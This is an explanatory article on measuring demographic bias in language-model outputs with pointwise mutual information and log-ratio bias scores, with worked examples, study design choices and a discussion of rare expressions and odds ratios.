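# Finding expressions tied to a demographic group in generated text: pointwise mutual information, bias scores and the problem of rare expressions

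## What the method is for and the idea behind it

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. Linguists first used it to find words that tend to appear together, such as "doctor" and "nurse". Researchers now also use it to find expressions that appear more often in a language model's texts about one demographic group than in its texts about another. An expression can be a single word, a sequence of words, or a set of variants counted as one.

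Such differences are often hard to see in a single text. Desimone and Alonso Alemany (2026), in *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs*, had Llama 3.3 70B write Spanish stories about characters with and without a disability in otherwise identical situations. One prompt asked for a story about Ana, a blind person who has a work meeting, and the matching prompt described her as wearing glasses instead. In the passage that scored highest for disability, Ana proves that with determination anyone can overcome obstacles, and her story becomes an inspiration to many. In a passage that scored towards no disability, Juan, who uses a wheelchair, goes through a park where friends share laughs.

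Neither passage contains a hostile word. "Inspiring" is a compliment, and it looks suspicious only when a reader knows that disabled characters are called inspiring far more often than others, perhaps where another character would be called "reliable". Critics use the term "inspiration porn" for stories in which disabled people exist mainly to motivate everyone else. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) reports a similar pattern in social media posts that three models wrote in the voice of disabled people. These posts were more positive than those real disabled people had written on Reddit, and the models wrote about topics such as career and entertainment disproportionately for personas without a disability.

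### Why a list of bad words is not enough

*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) describes several metrics that search generated text for openly offensive or negative language. Some count the words that appear on a list of hurtful terms. This catches open insults but can miss a biased passage whose words are each harmless on their own. Other metrics pass the text to a classifier, a second program that rates its toxicity or sentiment. Gallegos and colleagues note that some classifiers rate statements about disabled people as negative when they are not.

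Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) show in *Marked Personas* how far a list of stereotypes can mislead. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to describe imagined people of various races and genders, then checked the descriptions against existing lists of stereotypes about Black and white people. The words "tall" and "athletic" came up, but "violent", "lazy" and "criminal" never did. GPT-3.5's white personas even contained more of the words on the Black list than its Black personas did, so an auditor using only the list might have cleared the model. Comparing the descriptions with each other revealed differences between the groups. Asian women were "petite" and "delicate", Black women had "strength" and "resilience", and the words for white men were much plainer.

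PMI is an example of this second approach. The auditor starts without a list and uses the texts to find which expressions differ, but must then judge which differences matter.

The method compares texts about the group of interest, which is the demographic group whose portrayal the auditor wants to examine, with texts about a control group. The control group is often a default. Linguists call a category "marked" when speakers mention it and "unmarked" when they leave it unsaid. Cheng and colleagues point out that US texts tend to mention race for people who are not white and omit it for people who are. Bombieri and colleagues likewise used "a person", with no mention of disability, as their control, while Desimone and Alonso Alemany used a person with glasses. The results depend on this choice, because the words that distinguish a blind Ana from an Ana with glasses may not be the ones that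 distinguish her from an Ana with no description.

### Two senses of "bias"

The word "bias" has two meanings here, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. Gallegos and colleagues define social bias as "disparate treatment or outcomes between social groups" that grow out of historical and structural inequalities of power. Stereotyping and misrepresentation fall under it, as does outright discrimination. A difference in portrayal between two groups is bias in roughly this sense, or at least a reason to suspect it. (Stories about blind characters will mention braille more often than other stories do, and few people would object.)

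Statisticians use "bias" to mean an error that pushes a result in the same direction every time. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguish it from random error, which may distort a single measurement but evens out on average. A bathroom scale that always shows two kilos too much is biased in this sense, while one whose needle jitters around the right weight has only random error.

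A method for measuring social bias in a model can itself be statistically biased, meaning that it makes the same kind of error each time. Suppose a model's stories about disabled characters run longer than its other stories. Comparing raw counts will then make almost every word seem tied to disability, and generating more stories will not help. Dividing each count by the total length of the group's texts removes this error. Random error shrinks as more texts are generated, but for rare expressions it stays large enough to be the main weakness of pointwise mutual information (PMI).

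### How PMI works

The measure starts from the idea of independence. If two events have nothing to do with each other, the probability that both happen is the product of their separate probabilities. PMI divides the actual joint probability by that product and takes the logarithm:

PMI(x, y) = log [ P(x, y) / ( P(x) × P(y) ) ]

For two words x and y, P(x) and P(y) are the rates at which each word occurs in a body of text, and P(x, y) is the rate at which they occur together, for instance within a few words of each other.

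To move from two words to an expression and a group, let w stand for the expression and replace the second word with the event that the text is about group G. The joint probability P(w, G) equals P(w | G) × P(G), where P(w | G) is the rate of the expression within the group's texts. P(G) then appears above and below the line and cancels, which leaves the form that Desimone and Alonso Alemany use:

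PMI(w, G) = log [ P(w | G) / P(w) ]

The score compares how common an expression is in the texts about one group with how common it is in all the texts. In an invented example, a model has written 10,000 words about disabled characters and 10,000 words about control characters, and "inspiring" occurs 40 times in total.

| | Group of interest | Control group | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "inspiring" | 30 | 10 | 40 |
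| all other words | 9,970 | 9,990 | 19,960 |
| total | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

The rate in the texts about the group of interest is 30 / 10,000 = 0.003. The rate in all texts is 40 / 20,000 = 0.002. The ratio is 1.5, and the PMI is its natural logarithm, about 0.41. For the control group, the rate is 0.001, the ratio is 0.5 and the PMI is about −0.69.

A PMI of zero means that the expression is exactly as common in the group's texts as in the whole collection. A positive value means that it is more common in the group's texts, and a negative value means that it is less common. Raising e (the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718) to the power of the score gives the ratio of the group's rate to the overall rate, so 0.41 corresponds to about one and a half times the overall rate and −0.69 to about half of it. Some authors use base-2 logarithms instead, which changes the scale of the scores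 but not their ranking.

The two scores in the example are not equal and opposite, even though the two sets of texts are the same size, because "all texts" includes the group's own. If the group of interest supplies half the words, an expression that occurs only in its texts is twice as common there as overall, so the PMI cannot exceed the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, but it has no lower limit. Auditors usually correct for this asymmetry by subtracting the control group's PMI from that of the group of interest, and the difference is the bias score.

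PMI is also easy to confuse with mutual information, which is its average. PMI concerns one pairing, such as "inspiring" with the group of interest. Mutual information weights the PMI of every possible pairing by how often that pairing occurs, then adds the results. The table has four pairings, since "inspiring" and "any other word" can each occur with either group. Their weighted sum is only about 0.00026, because the other words make up 99.8 per cent of the text and are spread almost evenly between the groups. Mutual information is never negative, and it measures how much the choice of words depends on the group overall. Finding particular expressions requires the separate PMI values, because the average hides them.

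### From word association to stereotypes

The formula comes from information theory, the mathematics of transmitting messages. Robert Fano set it out in his 1961 book *Transmission of Information* and called it "mutual information", a term now used for the formula's average value.

In 1990 Church and Hanks applied the measure to words in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*. Psychologists knew that people respond faster to "nurse" after "doctor", and one influential study had asked a few thousand people what each of 200 words brought to mind. Church, at Bell Laboratories, and Hanks, at the dictionary publisher Collins, proposed to count words in newspaper text instead. In 44 million words from the Associated Press, "set" occurred 13,046 times and "off" 20,693 times. The two would be expected to occur together about six times by chance, but they did so 463 times,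 which gives a score of about 6.2 in base 2, or 4.3 in natural logarithms. "Set about" occurred 16 times against an expected 24, so it scored slightly below zero.

Church and Hanks wanted to help dictionary makers, but their counts also reflected a social bias. They kept track of word order and noticed that "man" came before "woman" 256 times and after it only 56 times. They listed this among "biases ranging from sexism to syntax" but did not discuss it further.

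Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017), in *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, looked for stereotypes in the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs for training programs to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The corpus was written by crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, but not the photo itself, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A worker who knew only that the photo showed a woman had to make up the other details, and could easily draw on stereotypes to do so.

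Some of the original captions were already biased. To find out what the workers had added, Rudinger and colleagues counted pairs made up of a word such as "women" in the original caption and a word in the new one. They dropped pairs that occurred fewer than five times and ranked the rest by PMI. The top five words for "women" included "actresses", "husbands" and "gossip", and the list for "men" included "supervisors" and "contractors". The pattern looked strongest in the new captions that were only possibly true, where the workers had the most freedom. There, "engineers" and "lumberjacks" appeared for men, and "bridesmaids" and "purses" for women.

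A few captions could be recognized as offensive without statistics. One worker, shown a picture of an African American man looking at butchered meat, wrote that a black man was in jail. But a single caption about gossiping women is unremarkable, so the association between women and gossip becomes visible only when the captions are counted.

The lists still need to be read with care. Of the top five words for "woman", only "hairdresser" passed the significance test that Rudinger and colleagues applied; "receptionist", which fits the stereotype just as well, did not. For many racial and national terms, the highest-scoring words were simply other races and nationalities, largely because workers who needed a false caption could take the true one and change the person's race. The weaker racial results don't show that the dataset is free of racial stereotypes, since Rudinger and colleagues thought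 the method might have missed some because the relevant words were too rare. The study also had no control group in the strict sense, because plain PMI compares each term with the whole dataset.

Researchers have since applied the method to text written by language models. For example, Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the crowdworkers' task to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B and found similar gender stereotypes. GPT-4's top words included "baking" for "woman" and "mowing" for "man".

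## Generating comparable texts and counting expressions

To count how often "inspiring" appears in texts about disabled people, researchers must first decide which texts, or which parts of a text, are about disabled people. Some name the group in the prompt. Others leave the group out of the prompt and sort the generated texts by the kind of person the model wrote about. Still others count only the words near terms such as "she" and "he".

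### Naming the group in the prompt

The two prompts about Ana, one blind and one with glasses, are a minimal pair, meaning they differ only in the words naming the group. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) used the same design for bedtime stories. In its prompts, a narrator such as a father or an aunt asked for a story for a child whose family came from a particular country. The two prompts in a pair differed only in whether the child was a daughter or a son. If the stories for sons use a word more often than those for daughters, by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from how the model responds to that one change.

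Stories generated from paired prompts can still differ purely by chance. One hero may go to sea and the other into a forest, so two stories reveal very little. The auditor therefore compares total expression counts over many stories.

When the prompt names the group, the auditor knows which group each text belongs to and can ask for equal numbers of texts for each group. This method also works for any group that has a name, including groups that no pronoun identifies, such as disabled people.

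The main objection to naming the group in the prompt is that it's artificial. Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025), in *More of the Same*, point out that most people who use these models never specify a social group. Naming the group may also exaggerate the stereotype, because it makes the group central to the task. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports evidence of this. When the prompt signalled the group through a person's name or took the form of an interview, words like "resilience" appeared less often in Black personas, and words like "heritage" appeared less often in non-white personas. However, a name is a less exact signal than a label, because it can also suggest age or social class.

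The auditor should also check whom the label describes. In the bedtime stories, the daughter or son is the listener, and the hero may be someone else. Muthukumarana and colleagues counted the words in the whole story, whichever character they described, so their results concern stories told to girls and boys rather than how the model portrays girls and boys as characters.

### Sorting the texts afterwards

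Mickel and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B for personas and biographies of people in 63 occupations, using prompts that didn't specify gender, such as "Generate a persona of a plumber". They then worked out each person's gender from the text.

Their rule assigns a text a gender by counting words. Words such as "she", "her", "female" and "Mrs" count as female, words such as "he", "his", "male" and "Mr" count as male, and "they" and "their" count as neutral. If the text contains no non-binary term (such as "nonbinary" or "they/them"), the rule picks female or male, whichever has the higher count. If the text does contain one, the rule picks a gender only if its count exceeds the other two combined. The rule discards any text that meets neither condition.

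Mickel and colleagues tested the rule on texts whose prompts had named the gender, so they knew the right answer. It was correct for 99.9 per cent of the texts about women, 99.8 per cent about men and 99.7 per cent about non-binary people. Almost all the rest were texts it could not assign. It assigned the wrong gender in fewer than one case in 10,000.

These figures probably make the rule look slightly better than it is, because a model asked to write about a woman is likely to make her gender clear. When the prompt did not specify gender, the rule could assign one to 98 per cent of Llama's texts and 94 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's, but only 80 per cent of GPT-3.5's. It is not known whether the unassigned fifth of GPT-3.5's texts resembles the rest.

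Pronouns work well for identifying gender in a short biography of one person, but less well in a long story. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) had ten models write story openings that averaged almost 1,400 words. They decided against using pronouns because "she" might refer to a minor character, and a first-person story may contain no gendered pronoun for its main character. Instead, they asked for the main character's full name and used a program that guesses gender from names. The program's guesses matched their labels in 98.8 per cent of 3,000 stories.

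The main drawback of sorting texts by gender after generating them is the number of texts required. Mickel and colleagues wanted at least 100 texts about women and 100 about men for each occupation and prompt, but the models wrote mostly about women, even in many occupations where men are the majority. If only one text in ten is about a man, finding 100 takes about 1,000 texts, which is roughly how many they needed on average.

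They dropped every occupation in which either gender made up less than 10 per cent of the texts, because a limit of 1 per cent would have required ten times as many texts. This left fewer than 36 of the 63 occupations for each model. The 10 per cent limit also ruled out analysing non-binary people, whom GPT-3.5 and Llama never wrote about unprompted. The method is therefore least useful where a model's assumptions are strongest, because a model that makes every receptionist a woman produces no texts about male receptionists for comparison.

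Two precautions matter more here than for minimal pairs. The words used to sort the texts will appear strongly tied to the group, so the auditor has to remove them from the results, as Mickel and colleagues did with pronouns. The auditor also has to compare texts within one occupation. If an auditor pools nurses with engineers, and most of the nurses are women, "ward" and "patient" will appear tied to women when they are tied to nursing.

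Pronouns don't reveal a character's religion, income or race. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had three language models read each story and extract 19 attributes of the main character. Another option is to prompt for texts that are easier to sort. The prompts in *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) specify "one clearly identifiable protagonist", and one version also requires the model to state that person's gender, race, religion and sexual orientation. Requiring these details gives every text a label, but brings back some of the artificiality that leaving the group out of the prompt was meant to avoid.

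The two approaches largely agree for gender. In every occupation and model that Mickel and colleagues could test, the words that distinguished women in the open-ended texts were closer in meaning to the words from prompts that named a woman than to those from prompts that named a man, and the reverse was true for men. So naming the group doesn't seem to create the pattern, though it may strengthen it.

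### Counting in a window

When a text is about several people, or has no prompt, like the news articles a model learned from, an auditor can count the words within a fixed distance of each gendered word. The stretch of text within that distance is called a window. The rate of "nurse" for women is then the number of times "nurse" appears in windows around female words, divided by the total number of words in those windows.

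Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, used windows to compare three collections of news and encyclopedia text with the output of small models trained on them. They tried sizes from 5 to 15 words and settled on 10 on each side. A small window captures words closely connected with the person, while a large one picks up the general topic. They also tried a window with no fixed limit, in which each further word counts 5 per cent less than the one before it.

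*On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2021) also used a window of ten, on English Wikipedia. The female list had eight words: "female", "woman", "girl", "sister", "she", "her", "hers" and "daughter". The male list had their counterparts.

The weakness of the method is that a word can appear near a gendered word without describing the same person. In "She thanked the surgeon and went home", the word "surgeon" counts towards women, although the surgeon may well be a man. Some of these errors cancel out over millions of words, but if a model often writes about firemen rescuing women, "fireman" will wrongly appear to describe women. The method also needs words that commonly refer to the group. Pronouns serve this purpose for gender, but a text about a blind character named Ana may use "blind" once and "Ana" forty times.

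Minimal pairs are usually the best starting point when an auditor generates the text. The auditor can then check whether the pattern holds in a smaller set of prompts that don't specify the group. Windows are more useful for text that already exists.

### Choosing the control group

The control group affects both the size of a difference and what it means. Suppose "inspiring" occurs 30 times per 10,000 words in stories about Ana, a blind person. The table shows invented rates for three possible controls.

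| Control prompt | "inspiring" per 10,000 words | Rate for blind Ana compared with this control | What the difference reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, with no description | 6 | 5 times as high | blindness, plus the effect of mentioning any trait at all |
| Ana, a person wearing glasses | 10 | 3 times as high | blindness compared with a minor, everyday trait |
| Ana, a deaf person | 25 | 1.2 times as high | blindness compared with another disability |

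A control prompt with no description is closest to how people normally write, and it shows the full contrast between a marked group and the default. But the two prompts then differ in more than the group, because only one mentions a personal trait, and a model may build its plot around any trait in the prompt.

Giving the control character glasses is one way to deal with this, because both prompts then describe the character's eyesight. Glasses are not a perfectly neutral marker, since stories about people who wear them may contain more books and studious characters. Words for these would appear at the control end of the ranking, but they would reflect associations with glasses more than with sighted people.

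Comparing a group with a parallel one, such as daughters with sons, treats both alike and suits studies in which neither group should count as the norm. However, the score cannot show which group's texts are unusual. A word may score high for sons because the model overuses it for sons or underuses it for daughters.

Comparing a group with a parallel group also hides whatever the two share. Cheng and colleagues found that "heritage" distinguished both Asian and Latine personas from white ones. If they had compared the Asian personas with the Latine ones, the word might not have stood out, and they might have missed that the model defines both groups by their ancestry.

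Cheng and colleagues used a control that mixes these types, because their prompts named the unmarked defaults, as in "a white man". For Black women, they kept only the words that distinguished the personas from those of white people and also from those of men. An auditor can use more than one control for other groups too. An expression that stands out against both an undescribed Ana and an Ana with glasses is less likely to do so only because of the control chosen.

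When there are many groups and no obvious pairs, each group's text can be compared with text in general. In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) studied seven groups, including lesbians and heterosexuals, and compared each word's probability for a group with its probability "not conditioned on any group".

### Prompts, repeats and length

A single pair of prompts covers only one situation. Stories about a work meeting use different words from stories about a walk in the park, and a stereotype may appear in only one of the two. Le Jeune and colleagues therefore combined 79 character descriptions with 36 situations, such as going to a job interview, which gave 2,844 stories per model in each of ten languages.

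The size of a measured difference can depend heavily on the setting. In the bedtime stories, Muthukumarana and colleagues counted words related to agency (action and achievement). For all 35 countries, these words were more common in stories for sons, but the difference ranged from 0.4 per cent for the Philippines to 16 per cent for Iran, so an audit that used only the Philippines would have found almost no difference.

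The wording of the instruction can also affect the results. When Le Jeune and colleagues told models to avoid stereotypes, the stories contained fewer stereotyped associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters made little difference. Cheng and colleagues varied the wording and length of six prompts and found no significant difference in the top words, so they pooled the results. Pooling is reasonable after such a check, as long as each group receives every prompt equally often.

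Text generation is also partly random, so the same prompt gives a different story each time. Muthukumarana and colleagues ran every prompt five times. Across runs, GPT-4.1's stories for sons had between about 2 per cent fewer and 3 per cent more agency words than its stories for daughters, even though each run covered up to 420 stories for each gender. An auditor who ran each prompt only once could have reported a difference in either direction. Words of warmth and closeness to others were less common for sons in all five runs.

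Each repeat should start in a new conversation, because otherwise the model may continue its previous story or avoid repeating it. Chen and colleagues did this by running 75 separate sessions per occupation. If only a fixed number of texts can be generated, it is generally better to cover more situations than to repeat a few many times, because a hundred stories about the same work meeting only show what the model writes about work meetings.

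The texts should also be of similar length. Dividing expression counts by the total number of words does not make a 50-word sketch comparable with a 1,000-word story, which has room for a plot. Muthukumarana and colleagues asked for 100 to 200 words, accepted texts of 80 to 220, and asked again up to three times if a text fell outside that range.

They also removed empty texts, fragments and refusals, which left 62,873 of 67,200 stories. Refusals need particular care because a model may refuse more often for one group than for another. In trial runs by Ostrow and Lopez, Gemini 1.5 Flash refused about a third of the prompts. If refusals stay in the collection, "sorry" and "cannot" may be counted as words associated with a minority. If the auditor deletes them, some situations may have texts left for only one of the two groups. To prevent this, Muthukumarana and colleagues kept a combination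 of model, country and narrator only if it had at least one usable story for a daughter and one for a son.

### From text to counts

A program first splits each text into words, usually after converting it to lowercase. The word lists of Cheng and colleagues contain "almondshaped" and "middleeastern", which have lost their hyphens. Removing hyphens does no harm if it is done everywhere, but a program that sometimes splits "almond-shaped" in two will divide its count among several entries.

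The next step is often to reduce words to their dictionary forms, or lemmas, so that "overcame" and "overcoming" both count as "overcome". This matters most in languages with many word endings, such as Spanish, where the adjective "dyslexic" has four forms. Reducing words to lemmas also loses some information. "Helping her neighbour" and "helped by her neighbour" both contain the lemma "help", although the character gives help in the first phrase and receives it in the second.

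Word sequences recover part of that information. An auditor learns more about a portrayal from "overcome obstacles" than from "overcome" or "obstacle" alone. Most possible sequences are useless fragments, so Desimone and Alonso Alemany dropped those that begin or end with a function word (a grammatical word like "the" or "and"). They would keep "friends and family" but not "the friends and". An auditor who counts both words and sequences must also avoid counting the same piece of text twice in the totals.

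Single function words are usually a nuisance. "An" was one of the top words for Asian personas in the study by Cheng and colleagues, presumably because the model kept writing "an Asian woman". Most auditors delete such words with a standard list, and Ostrow and Lopez kept only nouns, adjectives and verbs. (Mickel and colleagues instead adjusted the scoring method so that common words would rank lower.)

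Standard stop-word lists usually include "not", so removing the words on them can discard useful information. Negations such as "not", "neither" and "nor" were among the top words for non-binary personas, which could mean that the model describes non-binary people by what they are not. Cheng and colleagues add that the "non" in the group's name may be partly responsible. Negation also changes the meaning of other words, so Muthukumarana and colleagues did not count "brave" when the text said "not brave".

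The auditor then removes terms that merely name the group. Stories about blind people will contain "blind", which shows only that the model followed the prompt. Desimone and Alonso Alemany also let experts and people with lived experience exclude expected terms such as "cane" and "sign language".

An auditor can easily exclude too many words. "Hijab" was a top word for Middle Eastern personas, and Cheng and colleagues saw it as part of a stereotype that equates being Middle Eastern with being religious. An auditor who excluded it as an ordinary part of the description would miss this. It is safer to exclude only the words in the prompt and their variants at first, and to list doubtful terms separately for readers to inspect.

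### Merging variants

Even when words are counted as lemmas, a model can express one idea in so many ways that each version is rare. Desimone and Alonso Alemany therefore merged all sequences that contain the same lemmas, ignoring function words and word order. Three invented sentences illustrate this.

| Sentence | Sequence | Lemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ana overcame the obstacles. | overcame the obstacles | overcome, obstacle |
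| Overcoming obstacles made Ana stronger. | overcoming obstacles | overcome, obstacle |
| In the end, the obstacles overcame Ana. | obstacles overcame | overcome, obstacle |

Merging turns these three expressions, which occur once each, into one expression that occurs three times, and the larger count gives a steadier score. But the third sentence, in which Ana loses, means the opposite of the other two, and merging still counts it as a story of triumph.

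Keeping the word order would separate the third sentence from the others, but it would also separate "the obstacles that Ana overcame", which means the same as the first sentence. Ignoring word order also merges different meanings in the Spanish data, where one merged expression includes both "hacer del mundo" (roughly "to make the world") and "mundo la hizo" ("world made her"). Desimone and Alonso Alemany accept such errors in exchange for larger counts. That seems reasonable if the auditor reads a sample of the sentences behind each high-scoring merged expression.

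Merging by lemma also misses variants that share no content words, such as "overcame the obstacles" and "beat the odds". Valentini and colleagues recommend adding synonyms and other word forms by hand when counts are low. The auditor should do this before looking at the scores, to avoid favoring synonyms that make a suspected stereotype look stronger.

The most extreme form of merging treats a whole dictionary as one expression. Muthukumarana and colleagues counted all the words in ready-made lists for categories such as warmth, ability and career. The career list had only eight words and produced 320 matches in more than 62,000 stories, with none at all for several models. The larger lists produced plenty of matches, but these did not always agree with readers' impressions. When three reviewers compared 50 pairs of stories, their judgements of warmth correlated fairly well with the word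 counts (0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their judgements of ability hardly correlated at all (0.04). The sample is small, but it suggests that a list can produce many matches without measuring the quality it is meant to measure.

### Occurrences and text counts

Once the variants are settled, the auditor can count either all occurrences of an expression or the number of texts that contain it, which is its text count.

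Suppose a model writes 100 stories about blind characters and 100 control stories of the same length. "Piano" occurs 15 times in the stories about blind characters and 5 times in the control stories, so it is three times as common by total occurrences. However, the 15 occurrences come from 3 stories, each about a pianist, while the 5 control occurrences come from 5 different stories. If we count the stories that contain the word instead, "piano" is less common for blind characters, at 3 stories against 5.

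Occurrence counts are misleading here because words repeat within a text. Once a character is a pianist, the piano will come up repeatedly, so the 15 occurrences reflect only three choices of plot. A significance test that treats them as 15 separate observations will overstate the strength of the evidence.

Text counts avoid the problem and are easy to explain. To show how unevenly the model used the language of resilience, Cheng and colleagues reported the percentage of each group's personas that contained "resilient" or "resilience".

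Counting the texts that contain an expression ignores emphasis. A story that mentions courage once counts the same as one that mentions it in every paragraph. Text counts are also uninformative for very common expressions. Agency words appeared in more than 98 per cent of both the bedtime stories for daughters and those for sons, so only the number of occurrences could reveal a difference. Text counts are also more sensitive to length, because a longer text has more chances to contain any given word, and dividing by the number of texts does not correct for that.

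For rare expressions in texts of similar length, the text count is usually the better choice. Recording both counts takes little extra work, and when they differ as much as they do for "piano", the auditor can read the three stories.

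## Computing the bias score from counts

Once the auditor has the counts, computing the bias score takes one subtraction. For a group of interest GI and a control group GC, the two PMI values are:

PMI(w, GI) = log P(w | GI) − log P(w)

PMI(w, GC) = log P(w | GC) − log P(w)

Both contain log P(w), so that term cancels when we subtract one from the other:

bias score(w) = PMI(w, GI) − PMI(w, GC) = log [ P(w | GI) / P(w | GC) ]

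The bias score is therefore the logarithm of the ratio between the expression's two rates. In the earlier example, "inspiring" had a PMI of 0.41 with the group of interest and −0.69 with the control group. The difference is 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3, because the word was three times as common in the texts about the group of interest (30 occurrences against 10).

Without P(w), the score no longer depends on how much text each group contributes. Suppose the auditor doubles the control texts to 20,000 words and finds "inspiring" 20 times in them. The PMI with the group of interest rises from 0.41 to 0.59, although the word's frequency within each group's texts has not changed. The bias score stays at 1.10. It also has no upper limit, and swapping the two groups only changes its sign.

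Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the auditor estimates them from counts:

bias score(w) = log (count in GI / total in GI) − log (count in GC / total in GC)

The totals have to match what the auditor counted. A group's total is the number of words counted in its texts if the auditor counted occurrences of single words, or the number of texts if the auditor counted texts. For word sequences, each length has its own total. Desimone and Alonso Alemany avoid needing these separate totals by assuming that the ratio between the two groups' totals is the same for every length, since it depends mostly on how much text each group has. If that ratio is wrong by 5 per cent for three-word sequences, the scores of all three-word sequences shift by about 0.05, which rarely matters.

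### Reading the score

Raising e to the power of the score gives back the ratio of the two rates.

| Rate in the group of interest compared with the control group | Score in natural logarithms | Score in base 2 |
|---|---|---|
| half | −0.69 | −1 |
| equal | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 times | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| twice | 0.69 | 1 |
| 4 times | 1.39 | 2 |
| 10 times | 2.30 | 3.32 |

Doubling and halving give scores equally far from zero, so it is easy to compare expressions that are more common for different groups. For small differences, the score is close to the percentage difference, so 0.05 means about 5 per cent more common.

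A reader needs the base of the logarithm to recover the ratio from a score. Desimone and Alonso Alemany report a score of 1.57 for "convirtió en una inspiración" ("turned into an inspiration") and its variants, without stating the base. If they used natural logarithms, the expression was 4.8 times as common in the stories about disabled characters, but if they used base 2, it was 3 times as common. The base also changes what a cutoff removes. They discarded expressions with scores between −0.5 and 0.5, which removes those less than 1.65 times as common in one group as in the other with natural logarithms, or less than 1.41 times as common with base 2.

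### Five expressions

Suppose an auditor has counted 100,000 units for each group and wants to rank five expressions.

| Expression | Group of interest | Control group | Ratio of rates | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 60 | 2 | 0.69 |
| B | 12 | 6 | 2 | 0.69 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1.39 |
| D | 15 | 0 | none | infinite |
| E | 900 | 750 | 1.2 | 0.18 |

The ranking is D, C, then A and B tied, then E. This order is odd because C ranks above A with only five occurrences to A's 180, and one more occurrence of C in the control texts would halve its ratio. A and B have identical scores, although most people would trust the result for A far more. The score measures how large the difference in the counts is but not how much text it is based on, which the standard error reflects.

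D never appears in the control texts, so its ratio is 15 divided by zero. This is undefined, but auditors call the score infinite because the ratio grows without limit as the control rate approaches zero. Any expression missing from the control texts gets the same score, whether it appears once or 500 times in the group of interest. The raw score cannot rank these expressions against each other, so auditors usually adjust zero counts before ranking, for instance by adding a small amount to every count.

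### Differences and odds

An auditor could subtract the rates instead of dividing them. Per 100,000 units, E occurs 150 more times in the texts about the group of interest, A 60 more, D 15 more, B 6 more and C 3 more. This nearly reverses the ranking. The difference is never infinite, and it shows how many extra occurrences a reader would meet. But common words dominate it. If a model uses "day" slightly more often for one group, that small relative imbalance can outrank a much larger one in a rarer word such as "inspiring". It is therefore better to find distinctive expressions with the ratio, then use the difference to judge how much of the text they affect.

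Many studies use the odds ratio. The odds of an expression are its count divided by the count of everything else, and the odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in the other. For A this gives

(120 / 99,880) / (60 / 99,940) = 2.001

which is almost exactly the ratio of the rates. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts*, the published version of their 2021 paper, showed that the bias score is approximately the logarithm of the odds ratio whenever the expression makes up a small part of each group's total. Dividing by "everything else" is then nearly the same as dividing by everything. For all five expressions in the table, the two scores agree to two decimal places. The benefit is that statisticians already have simple formulas for the uncertainty of a log odds ratio.

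The condition holds for almost any single expression in running text. Valentini (2025) gives the example of "ping" and "pong" in *Estimación de sesgos en textos con Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*, a master's thesis on the same measure. These two words very often appear together, but each has many more other neighbours within a window of several words.

For text counts, the odds ratio can differ considerably from the ratio of the rates. If an expression appears in 60 of 100 texts about the group of interest and in 30 of 100 control texts, the ratio of the rates is 2 and the bias score is 0.69. The odds are 60/40 and 30/70, so the odds ratio is 3.5 and its logarithm is 1.25. Reading 3.5 as "three and a half times as common" would considerably overstate the difference.

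Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) applied the odds ratio to reference letters in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*. They had ChatGPT write 120 letters from a name, gender, age and occupation. Because 120 letters are too few to score words individually, they pooled words into nine categories. Masculine words had an odds ratio of 1.25 and agentic words (those presenting someone as a leader or initiator) had 1.18, so both were more typical of the letters for men. Words about personal life had 0.84 and feminine words 0.85, so both were more typical of the letters for women. Professional words had an odds ratio of 1.00.

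Such values are awkward to compare without logarithms, because those that lean towards women all fall between 0 and 1. The logarithms are 0.22 for masculine words and −0.17 for personal ones, so the masculine words lean towards men somewhat more than the personal ones lean towards women.

For their main experiment, Wan and colleagues generated thousands of letters from biographies and ranked single words. ChatGPT's top ten adjectives for women included "warm", "emotional" and "stunning", and those for men included "respectful" and "reputable". But "weekly" was also in the top ten for women, and in letters by Alpaca, a smaller model, "orange" was in the top ten for men. Neither is an obvious stereotype, and chance or a few unusual biographies seem more likely explanations. Using a ratio of odds instead of a ratio of rates doesn't solve this problem. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*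 (2025), which examines caste and religion in generated stories, notes that infrequent words tend to dominate rankings by plain log odds.

The choice of total can also distort an odds ratio. Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, compared climate messages that three models wrote for men and women and for different age groups. For word categories, the total was the number of words in all the categories combined, not in the messages. Suppose the messages for men contain 30 words about leadership and 20 about warmth, while an equal number of messages for women contain 20 of each. The odds of warmth are 20/30 for men and 20/20 for women, an odds ratio of 0.67. Warmth looks typical of messages for women, although the model used the same number of warm words for both. Dividing by the total length of the messages avoids this.

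Recomputing a published score from its counts takes a minute and sometimes turns up a mistake. In Islam's worked example, "driven" makes up 25 of 500 adjectives in messages for men and 10 of 600 in messages for women. The word is 3 times as common for men, which gives a bias score of 1.10. The odds ratio is 3.11, or 2.93 after adding 1 to each count as Islam does, but the paper prints 2.47.

### Early use on generated text

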